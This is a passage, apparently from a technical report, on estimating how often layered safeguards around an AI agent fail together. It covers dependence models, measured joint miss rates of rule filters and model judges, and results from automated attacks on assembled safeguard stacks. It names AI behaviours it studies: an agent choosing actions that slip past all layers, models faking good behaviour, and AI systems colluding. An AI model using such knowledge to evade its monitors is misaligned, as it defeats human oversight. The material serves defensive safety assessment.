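A human reviewer who sees the judge's verdict may make a mistake because the judge made one. Human reliability analysts often represent this with the dependence levels in THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, from a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. Suppose someone working alone would fail at a task with probability N. THERP gives the probability of failure after an earlier, related task has already failed. For a reviewer with an N of 0.2, the levels are:

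| Dependence | Formula | C's miss rate after B has missed | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.2 | 0.0015 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.24 | 0.0017 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.31 | 0.0021 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.6 | 0.0035 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.0055 |

At complete dependence, P is the same as if the company had no reviewer. It crosses the company's limit between low and moderate dependence.

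Every formula in the table can be written as N + w(1 − N), where w is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One can interpret w as the share of cases in which the reviewer simply accepts the judge's verdict. Swain and Guttmann chose the levels by judgement, and an analyst can use values in between. P reaches 0.002 when w is about 1/8.

Hiring better reviewers does not help much if they still defer to the judge. At high dependence, cutting N from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers the reviewer's miss rate only from 0.6 to 0.51 on actions that the judge missed. Hiding the judge's verdict until the reviewer has decided might help more.

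An ordinary test could also be misleading. Suppose the company tests the reviewer on a representative set of harmful actions with the judge's verdict on the screen, and the reviewer accepts that verdict half the time. Because the judge is usually right, the reviewer's overall miss rate falls from 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.125. But the reviewer now misses 60% of the actions that the judge missed, so P more than doubles. To detect this, the company needs to test the reviewer specifically on those actions.

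### One unknown miss rate for several layers

Layers can also be linked through what the analyst doesn't know. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan drew attention to this link in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), and nuclear analysts now call it the *state-of-knowledge correlation*.

Suppose the company runs two judges of the same design and has one uncertain estimate, q, for the miss rate of both. For any given value of q, the two judges miss actions independently. If q is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, the probability that both judges miss an action is (0.02² + 0.18²) / 2 = 0.0164, because either both judges are good or both are bad. Squaring the mean of q, which is 0.1, understates this probability as 0.01.

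In general,

mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q

This resembles the formula for actions of varying difficulty, but here the variance comes from epistemic uncertainty. For a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is five times its median, as in the range for the judge, the mean of q² is e^0.957 ≈ 2.6 times the square of the mean of q. The factor is slightly lower if the analyst caps miss rates at 1. If the 95th percentile is twice the median, the factor is 1.2.

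To include this in a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst draws one value of q in each run and uses it for both judges. Drawing two separate values is an easy mistake because the judges appear as separate events in the fault tree.

Different layers can share uncertainty too. Suppose that the same red team tested all three layers and that the errors in the three estimates are perfectly correlated on the log scale. The median of P stays at 0.0015, but the mean rises from 0.0024 to about 0.0056.

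### A simple guard that may be perfect

For one kind of design, Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid the need to estimate how often two protections fail together. Their system has a complex main channel and a simple backup, and either of them can bring the system to a safe state. The backup is simple enough that it might be *perfect*, meaning that it would never fail however long it operated. Instead of estimating the backup's failure rate, assessors estimate the probability that it is imperfect. Then

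P(system fails) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Perfection is a property of the backup that stays the same on every demand. Knowing that the backup is imperfect therefore doesn't change the probability that the main channel will fail on a given demand, so the two probabilities multiply. The product is an upper bound on the probability of system failure because Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does.

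The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The plant's main protection system was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. It had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

Assessors' estimates for the two channels may still be linked. If the main channel fails in testing, for instance, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby cover such concerns by adding a separate probability, here called k, that a common fault defeats both channels:

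P(system fails) ≤ k + P(main channel fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

The value of k used here, 10⁻⁵, comes from British nuclear guidance, which recommends not claiming a lower probability for common-cause failures. If the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering both probabilities to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would stay just above 10⁻⁵ because of k.

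Another approach avoids k by stating a level of confidence in each claim. Littlewood and Rushby summarize the rule for combining the claims as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that the main channel's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that the backup's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

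None of the three layers in the running example could serve as the backup, because all three are known to miss harmful actions and a single observed failure refutes a claim of perfection. The rule filter comes closest because it is conventional software, but it has to recognize every kind of harmful action, and even the 174-rule layer in Yang's tests missed some.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, limit such claims to guards that use no AI or machine learning, because nobody understands how learned components operate internally well enough to show that they will always work. One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted area. A conventional navigation system can check this and override the AI if necessary.

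For the company's agent, a comparable guard might be backup storage that blocks all deletions for 30 days, whoever requests them. It works without any judgment about whether a deletion is harmful, and a stray password does not bypass it because the block is built into the storage itself. Suppose the company estimates a 1% chance that this guard is imperfect and treats everything else as the main channel. Under the worst possible dependence among the other layers, their probability of failing together is the Fréchet bound of 0.0505. The probability that a harmful deletion goes through is then at most 0.0505 × 0.01, or about 0.0005 per demand. This is a quarter of the company's limit, which would still be met with a k of up to 0.0015.

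The bound assumes that an imperfect guard always fails, so it already allows for an agent that exploits a flaw in the guard every time. The bound might not hold if the agent tried harder to get past the other layers after finding such a flaw, because the two events would then no longer be independent.

The larger limitation is that the storage guard does nothing about an agent that leaks customer data or writes a misleading report, and it is hard to see what simple rule would prevent a misleading report. A full sandbox covers more, but it usually contains too much code to claim credibly that it is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose probability of failure is too small to matter in practice.

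Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) recommends strongly assured guards of this kind when only weak evidence supports an AI component. None of the company or government safety frameworks they examined mentioned diversity or defence in depth. OpenAI's 2026 description of overlapping safeguards suggests this is changing, although overlapping layers are not the same as a guard that might be perfect.

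### Copulas

A *copula* is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint distribution. In the common Gaussian version, each layer has a hidden score for every action, drawn from a bell curve. The layer misses the action if the score falls below a cut-off chosen to give the layer's miss rate. The analyst sets a correlation, ρ, between the scores of each pair of layers. This method works for any number of layers with different miss rates, and it can also link uncertain inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation.

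In a Gaussian copula, the dependence between layers weakens as failures become rarer. With a ρ of 0.5 and two layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions, the second layer misses 32% of the actions that the first one missed. If each layer misses only 0.1% of harmful actions, this share drops to 5%, and it approaches zero as the layers improve further. In a beta factor model, this share never falls below β.

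A copula based on Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve, keeps rare failures linked. With the same ρ and four degrees of freedom, the figure levels off at about 25%. The two copulas might fit test results for ordinary actions equally well but give very different probabilities for rare joint misses. An analyst who uses a copula should therefore try more than one, especially if the layers are very reliable.

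### Choosing values without a failure history

These models are hard to apply to AI safeguards because nobody has the data. The nuclear industry has recorded common-cause failures for decades and still struggles to estimate its alpha factors, and AI layers have no such record. Like Butler and Finelli, Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence to the level that critical systems need, but they add that tests can support modest confidence and reveal signs of dependence.

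Part of the answer is that leaving β out of the model does not avoid the problem, because it amounts to setting β to zero. The analyst can instead scan a range of values to find the point at which the safety claim fails. For the company's limit of 0.002, those points are:

| Parameter | Value at which P reaches 0.002 |
|---|---|
| β, with three layers that each miss 0.1 | 0.005 |
| w, the share of cases in which the reviewer accepts the judge's verdict | 0.125 |
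| φ between the filter and the judge | 0.04 |

The company then only needs to know whether β is above or below these values. A β of 0.005 means that only one miss in 200 has a cause that defeats all three layers. A value that low would be very hard to defend for layers that examine the same action, given that one model judge in Yang's tests missed about half of the actions that another had missed. The scan therefore shows that the company cannot rely on its safety claim, even without a good estimate of β.

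If the company could accept a limit of 0.02, the claim would hold up to a β of about 0.19. That value is within the range people might reasonably dispute, so the scan would show what the company needs to measure but not whether the system passes.

The scan also covers only the kinds of dependence that the analyst has included, and each value in the table assumes the other kinds are absent. P also reaches the limit when any two kinds are each set to half their table values, so the analyst should vary them jointly as well as one at a time.

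## Measured dependence between AI safeguards

In the running example, a φ of only 0.04 between the filter and the judge raises P to the company's limit, so the company needs to know how often real safeguards miss the same actions. Two studies from August and October 2026 measured this, one on safeguards around a chatbot and the other on layers that check an agent's actions.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

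Yang tested a stack much like the one in the running example, with one rule layer and four model judges. The test set has 1,119 proposed actions, and its labels mark 560 of them as actions that a safeguard should block. Every layer gave a verdict on every action: allow, warn, block, or review, which passes the action to a human. If review counts as a catch, the results for two of the pairs are:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
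|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The judge missed 9% of the actions that got past the rule layer, close to its overall miss rate, but 49% of those that got past the other judge.

If the company's filter and judge had the median φ from these tests, 0.014, P would be 0.0017, still within the limit of 0.002. If the company replaced the filter with a second judge that also misses 10% of harmful actions, the median φ for two judges, 0.43, would raise P to 0.0071.

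Yang also counted how many extra actions a new layer catches when added to three judges, this time counting review as a miss. The rule layer caught 17 to 28 of the actions that all three judges had missed, depending on the three judges. A fourth judge caught 0 to 13. An extension of the rule layer for cloud systems cut the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught none of the actions that all three judges had missed. An importance measure that assumes independence would show the extension lowering the joint miss rate by a fifth.

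### The number of equivalent layers

The earlier figure of 1.97 layers for three layers with a common cause comes from Yang's formula for *multiplication-equivalent layers*:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.3. For the rule layer and the judge, g is 0.119 and n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = 2.06. A value above 2 means the two layers missed the same actions slightly less often than independent layers would.

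The Fréchet upper bound on the joint miss rate sets a floor for n:

n ≥ ln(lowest miss rate) / ln g

The minimum n is 1 only if all the layers have the same miss rate. For the company's three layers, it is ln 0.05 / ln 0.1 = 1.3, and a measured n of 1.3 would mean that the filter and the reviewer catch nothing that the judge misses. In the earlier example, where some actions are hard for all three layers, the joint miss rate is 0.0195, so n is 1.7.

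A weak layer can look independent if you ignore the floor. A simple blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions, yet its n with the judges was 1.91 to 1.97. The floors for those pairs were 1.83 to 1.88, so these values provide almost no evidence about independence.

When review was counted as a miss, pairs of judges had an n of 1.22 to 1.44, and the rule layer paired with one judge had an n of 1.86 to 2.09. All of these pairs had floors below 1.2. Yang added a fifth judge from DeepSeek, which had built none of the others. Its pairs with the other judges had an n of 1.26 to 1.34, so using judges from different companies seems to add little independence.

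### Counting escalation as a catch

One judge returned "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other layer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if review counts as a catch, the best of the four judges, but an ordinary 9.8% if review counts as a miss. Changing this rule reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting review as a catch favoured this judge every time. For example, it appeared to catch 21 actions that the other three judges had missed, but for eight of them it had only returned "review".

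The study had no human reviewer, so it could not show which rule was right. With a reviewer like C, who misses one harmful action in five, the answer would lie between the two. The judge would let through 1.4% of harmful actions directly, and the reviewer would miss a fifth of the 8.4% that the judge escalated, for a total of 3.1%. This assumes C's average miss rate, but the actions that the judge escalates could easily be harder than average for a person too.

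### Why independence remains unproven

The low correlation between the rule layer and the judges does not prove that they are independent, so Yang ran an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any dependence above a chosen size. The test used the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that the judge misses an action that the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one that the rules caught. Independent layers have an odds ratio of 1. Yang chose an acceptable range of 0.5 to 2 before running the test, but after seeing results from an earlier set of judges.

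When review counted as a catch, none of the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge passed. The widest 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10, and the narrowest from 0.36 to 1.35. The narrowest failed only on the low side, where the two layers would miss the same actions less often than independent layers would. A safety case needs only the upper limit, which was below 2 for two of the four pairs, at least before correcting for testing four pairs at once.

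But an odds ratio of 2 would still be too high for the company. With miss rates of 0.1 and 0.05, the filter and the judge would both miss at a rate of 0.0088, and P would rise to 0.0023. The analyst should therefore derive the acceptable range from the limit on P, since a system could fall within a conventional range and still exceed the limit.

A second test checked only whether φ was below 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did two judges whose errors were clearly linked (odds ratio 8.5). Yang had decided in advance that a limit this loose could not show independence.

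### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, which anyone can download and run. The safeguards were two text filters, a guard model that classifies requests and answers, two probes that read the protected model's internal state, a cautious system prompt, and a method that takes a majority vote over altered copies of the request. An automated attacker tried to obtain 100 kinds of harmful answer. The study separates three quantities:

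- *Same behaviour*: the attacker works against each safeguard separately, with different prompts, and the analyst checks whether it obtains the same kind of harmful answer past both.
- *Same input*: both safeguards receive an identical prompt, as the formula for φ requires.
- *Assembled stack*: the attacker faces all the safeguards at once, in the order in which they run.

None of these can replace another. For instance, two safeguards may both fail on the same behaviour, but each only on prompts that the other would have stopped.

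#### The control without safeguards

For the same behaviour on Vicuna, the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model had a φ of 0.49 to 0.65. These values are high, but Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack repeatedly on the bare model, and the outcomes of two such runs had an average φ of 0.620. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded this control, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind the control differed by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore did not show that any pair of safeguards had failures more alike than those of two attacks on a model with no safeguards.

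Much of the correlation arises because the bare model gives some harmful answers more readily than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for this difference, the average φ of the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2 it fell by only 34%.

Layers can fail together because some actions are hard for all of them or because they share a design. The cause does not affect the value of P, since the harmful action executes either way, but it matters for choosing a remedy. If a shared base model causes the joint misses, a different base model should help, but it may do little about actions that are hard for every layer.

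#### Safeguards that do nothing

On identical inputs, four of the seven safeguards let nearly every attack through and returned the bare model's answer. Two of them blocked none of 800 prompts, and their φ with each other was 1.000 only because neither did anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend testing the bare model on the same prompts, because a safeguard whose results match the bare model's adds no protection.

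The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, so its failures varied too little for φ to mean much.

#### The assembled stack

The usual shortcut is to test each safeguard alone and combine the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this by counting the behaviours on which every safeguard had failed separately, and then attacked the assembled system. Without the guard model, which stopped almost everything, the attacker's success rates against the other six were:

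| Measure | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 0.647 | 0.053 |
| Six safeguards, combined from separate tests | 0.473 | 0.013 |
| Six safeguards, attacked together | 0.573 | 0.063 |

The combined figure was too low on both models, even though it allows for behaviours that are hard or easy for every safeguard. Multiplying the separate rates does not allow for such behaviours. On Vicuna, multiplying the six rates would give about 0.14, a quarter of the measured rate.

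Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attack probably explains part of it. One text filter blocked none of the 800 prompts and the other blocked seven, so they had little chance to interact. Even so, the attacker beat the two filters together on 72% of behaviours, while combining the results of their separate tests gives 65%. If two separate attacks on the bare model each succeed on 74% of behaviours, with a φ of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%. Combining separate tests therefore counts some of the attacker's chance failures as protection. Whatever the cause of the gap, the combined figure makes the stack look safer than it is.

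The study attacked four pairs of safeguards as assembled systems, and each pair let through at least as many attacks as its stronger member did alone. All six safeguards together did better than the best single one on Vicuna, but not on Llama-2.

### Correlated errors across language models

Much larger studies have compared language models on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

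Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the AI company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. An analyst who groups layers by their known shared components could miss a common cause like this.

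These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong. They do not show how common such questions are, so they are not joint miss rates. If a judge can only allow or block, its only possible error on a harmful action is to allow it, so two judges that are both wrong about the action always agree.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often models are wrong on the same items. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

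Kohli converts the average φ between judges into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same average φ, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. This formula describes the value of pooling votes, whereas Yang's describes how often every layer misses, so it is a coincidence that Yang's formula also gives about 2.6 for Kohli's nine judges.

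The two studies that estimated shared difficulty among judges disagree about how much it explains. Kohli found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Yang attributed 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses to it, depending on how the calculation measured difficulty and treated review. The results probably differ partly because Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among human annotators, while Yang used the errors of other layers, and the sentences that people find ambiguous are not necessarily the ones that models misjudge.

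How a system combines its judges can matter as much as their correlation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A stack of safeguards benefits from that one correct judge if any layer can block an action, but loses the benefit if the judges decide by majority vote.

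### Redundant sensors in automated driving

Designers of self-driving cars began relying on independence before AI developers did. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes that the errors of different sensors are approximately independent, because proving safety without further assumptions would take more than a billion hours of driving. It bases this assumption on physical differences between the sensors. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but it might make a camera miss an object and lidar report one that isn't there.

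Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested whether neural networks make errors independently. By their formula, testing two independent subsystems would in one scenario require almost 29,000 times less data than testing the whole system directly. But even networks with different training data, architectures and starting weights had an error correlation of about 0.60. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero, but also made the individual networks less accurate.

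Giving the networks different views of the same object, to simulate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the expected savings. The experiments used small image collections, such as handwritten characters, so the value of 0.60 does not apply to cameras and radar on a road.

Real sensors can fail together in known ways. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object that both radar and lidar fail to distinguish from the background. Using sensors based on different physical principles can reduce such shared weaknesses but not remove them.

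According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps working. The assumption is less reasonable for calibration errors, which shift the measurements while every sensor still appears to work, or for software faults that corrupt the data before the system combines it. An AI agent's safeguards could have a similar problem if the filter and the judge both received actions through software that cut off long commands. Both would work correctly on incomplete text, and a test that gave them the full text would not reveal the fault.

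### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

For some protections, nobody has joint miss rates, and an analyst can only list the conditions under which each might fail. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, did this for seven techniques meant to make AI systems behave as intended:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer
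- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model does the rating
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which changes how a model represents concepts such as honesty internally
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals
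- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one

They compared these with seven *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing:

| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
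| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
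| Training for good behaviour generalizes in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share six failure modes, so using both may add little protection over using either alone. Debate and representation engineering share only one, and Dung and Mai consider them a promising combination if they prove compatible. In a fault tree, each shared failure mode could be modeled as a common-cause event.

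The table contains no probabilities, so it doesn't show how likely any shared failure mode is. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some entries are open to dispute. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Most of the techniques act during training, so they would affect how often the company's agent proposes harmful actions rather than add further layers to A, B and C.

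### When an adversary chooses the inputs

A measured φ describes how the layers performed on one set of inputs, and an intelligent adversary would choose different ones. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then look for a version that the judge also misses. Yang acknowledges this and warns against treating an n near 2 as protection from an attack aimed at inputs that both layers miss.

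In the running example, the three layers miss 73%, 41% and 65% of hard actions, and their misses within that group are independent, so φ is zero. An agent that proposed only hard actions would get 19% of them past all three layers, about ten times the rate for the ordinary mix. An analyst who looked only at φ would think that the layers had become more independent, although the risk had risen.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that a safeguard's strength depends on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of attempts by one automated attacker but 19% by another with about a thirtieth of the search budget. They conclude that the theory of redundant components does not fully apply to AI safeguards, because it assumes a fixed distribution of demands.

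Their answer is to attack the assembled system and measure how much gets through. This includes any interactions between the layers, without estimating φ or assuming anything about independence. It is a good reply to the objection that correlations are irrelevant, because it measures the joint miss rate that the safety case needs instead of correlations.

The measured rate still applies to only one attacker, and a better attacker might get more through. The full stack of seven safeguards on Llama-2 stopped all 300 attempts, but Alotaibi and Ahmed report only that the attacker found no way through within its budget. A direct test also doesn't show which layer to replace when too many attacks get through. Yang suggests using correlations to choose the layers and then testing the assembled stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed are less optimistic about using correlations this way because their pairwise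 values were too uncertain to show which safeguards duplicated each other.

The objection matters less when harmful actions are accidental. An agent that deletes backups by mistake is not looking for weaknesses, so a representative set of actions should give a reasonable estimate of the joint miss rate. If the agent learns from blocked attempts, or if an outsider controls it, the company should instead use the rate measured by attacking the assembled system, and assume that a stronger attacker would do better.

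### Old models and fixed test sets

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. Results also differed considerably between the two. Without safeguards, the attacker succeeded on about 74% of behaviours on Vicuna and 15% on Llama-2. The three estimates of the control correlation on Llama-2 averaged 0.304 but ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide a range for a useful comparison with the safeguards. A safety case for a current system should therefore not use the control value of 0.620 or the 71% share for difficulty.

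If the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, judges built on newer and more accurate models will make errors that are more alike. Their joint miss rate could still fall, because they would also make fewer errors. But the gap between the true joint miss rate and the rate calculated by multiplying their individual miss rates would probably grow.

Yang's judges are much more recent, but their miss rates varied between versions and test conditions. One judge missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while an earlier version missed 21 in a separate run. The correlations were more stable. When Yang repeated the tests with fixed versions, pairs of judges had an n of 1.20 to 1.37, and the rule layer with one judge had an n of 1.88 to 2.18, again counting review as a miss. A company might therefore expect two general-purpose judges to miss many of the same actions after an update, but it would have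 to measure their miss rates again.

The results for the rule layer depend more on the test set. Yang also built the rule layer, tuned it on one of the three sets of actions, and added rules after a second set exposed gaps. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of those two sets, but 53% in the third, which covers areas such as cloud systems that the standard rules do not target. On 558 risky scripts from another research team, the rule layer missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On those scripts, the rule layer's pairs with the judges were only about halfway between the floor and independence. The low φ of 0.014 may therefore hold only for the kinds of action the rules cover well.

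Neither study tested a human reviewer. If the company accepts a φ of 0.014 for the filter and the judge but knows nothing about which of their joint misses the reviewer would catch, P could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0064.

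## Combining sub-models of different kinds

Most of the running example needed only one small fault tree. A larger safety case usually needs several kinds of model, such as a fault tree for the safeguards, test statistics for the judge and expert judgement about the bypass. The combined result can be wrong even if each of these *sub-models* is correct, because a number's meaning can change when it is passed from one model to the next.

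### What each kind of model represents well

A *formalism* is a type of model with its own rules. The common ones have different strengths:

| Formalism | Represents well | Represents poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Combinations of failures that cause the top event | Timing and dependence |
| Event tree | The order of events after a demand | Causes that several branches share |
| Bayesian network | Dependence, uncertain causes, new evidence | Feedback loops |
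| Markov model | Failure and repair over time | Systems with many components |
| Simulation | Behaviour too complicated for a formula | Very rare events |
| Statistical estimate from tests | Failure rates under the test conditions | Conditions that the tests left out |
| Expert judgement | Quantities without data | Anything that needs a known error rate |

A *Markov model* lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. Portinale and Bobbio (2013) compare such models with fault trees in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*. A Markov model can include any interaction between components, but 20 components that can each either work or fail have more than a million possible states. Fault trees stay manageable at that size, mainly because they treat basic events as independent. An analyst can therefore use a Markov model for the few components where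 timing matters and feed its result into a fault tree.

### Joining two models step by step

An *interface variable* is a quantity that one sub-model outputs and another takes as input. Suppose the company wants to replace its fixed estimate for the bypass, d = 0.0005, with the result of a Markov model of stray passwords. The model has two states, "password present" and "no password". A password appears about once a year and stays for 3.5 days on average before a scan removes it, so one is present about 0.95% of the time.

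The analyst first writes down what d means in the fault tree, which is the probability that the agent gets around all three layers, given that it has proposed a harmful action. The Markov model gives only the fraction of time that a password is present, so the analyst also needs the probability that the agent uses a password when there is one. If that probability is 0.05, d is 0.0095 × 0.05, or about 0.0005, as before.

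The next thing to check is the *conditioning event*, the circumstances in which the probability applies. The fraction of time a password is present is the right input only if harmful proposals are as common with a password present as without one. If they are three times as common with one present, a password is present on about 2.8% of demands. Then d is 0.0014 and P is 0.0024, which is above the company's limit of 0.002.

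The units have to match as well. The Markov model can also produce a yearly frequency of new passwords, but a fault tree whose probabilities are per demand cannot use it. A similar problem arises in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022). For underwater and ground vehicles, the paper joins a hazard study, a quantitative fault tree and a statistical model of a machine-learning classifier. It measures the classifier's reliability as the probability of misclassification per random input drawn from an *operational profile*, a distribution of what the system will meet in use.

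A safety target may instead apply per hour or per mission. A classifier that gets one image in a million wrong and processes ten images a second makes an error about every 28 hours on average. But if it tends to misread the same object many times in a row, the errors come in clusters, and the failures that matter happen less often than once every 28 hours.

If the interface variable is uncertain, the analyst should pass on a distribution instead of a single value. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car. It uses a hazard analysis and a fault tree to find conditions, such as fog or poor lighting, that affect the car's object detector. A Bayesian network then combines these conditions with uncertainty about the detector and its data. While the car is operating, the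 network uses current sensor readings to produce a mean and a variance for the safety estimate.

A mean and a variance for each variable are not enough if two variables depend on the same unknown. In the earlier example with hard and easy actions, the miss rates of the filter and the judge both depend on h, the share of harmful actions that are hard:

a = 0.03 + 0.70h

b = 0.01 + 0.40h

Suppose the company thinks h is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. The analyst should pass on *joint samples*, pairs of miss rates that come from the same value of h. The pairs are (0.044, 0.018) and (0.156, 0.082), and their products average 0.0068. Multiplying the mean miss rates instead gives only 0.005.

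Even 0.0068 is far below the correct joint miss rate of 0.0302. Joint samples account for the company's uncertainty about h, but the product ab within each sample still treats the layers as independent. They are not independent, because the same action can be hard for both layers to catch. The analyst has to include this shared cause in the combined model to get the right answer.

### Turning a fault tree into a Bayesian network

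A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. An arrow runs from one variable (the parent) to another that depends on it directly. Each variable has a table with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

Portinale and Bobbio show that an analyst can translate any fault tree into such a network:

1. Create one variable for each basic event, even if the event appears in several places in the tree.
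2. Create one variable for each gate, and connect everything as in the tree.
3. Fill in the gates' tables with zeros and ones. An AND gate fails with probability 1 if all its parents fail, and with probability 0 otherwise.
4. Give each basic event its probability of failure.

The running example's network then produces the same P as its fault tree, 0.0015. But a network can also work backward from a failure to its likely causes. Portinale and Bobbio show this for an industrial controller with three parallel channels, which has a 22% probability of failing within 400,000 hours. Before anyone knows whether the controller has failed, a given input unit is slightly more likely to be broken than an output unit (0.106 against 0.093). Once the controller is known to have failed, the output unit is more likely to be broken (0.204 against 0.172), because the design has more redundancy on the input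 side.

The translation also lets the analyst model relationships that a fault tree can't represent. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) describes Bayesian networks as a generalization of fault trees, in which conditional probabilities can replace strict AND and OR relationships. Portinale and Bobbio give the example of a controller with two power supplies and a spare that it shares with other systems. If the spare is available 30% of the time, losing both main supplies causes a failure with probability 0.7, so the analyst enters 0.7 instead of 1 in the gate's conditional probability table.

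For the company, it is useful to add a variable for whether an action is hard, with arrows to the filter and the judge. P then rises to 0.0065, as it did when the event tree was split by difficulty. The network also changes the diagnosis after an incident. The probability that a harmful action used the bypass, given that it executed, is 33% in the original tree but 8% in the network, so an investigator who trusted the tree would probably spend too long looking for stray passwords.

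However, the tables can become very large. A variable with ten two-valued parents needs 1,024 rows. Software can fill in the rows for a gate, but someone has to estimate them for anything else.

### Sensitivity functions

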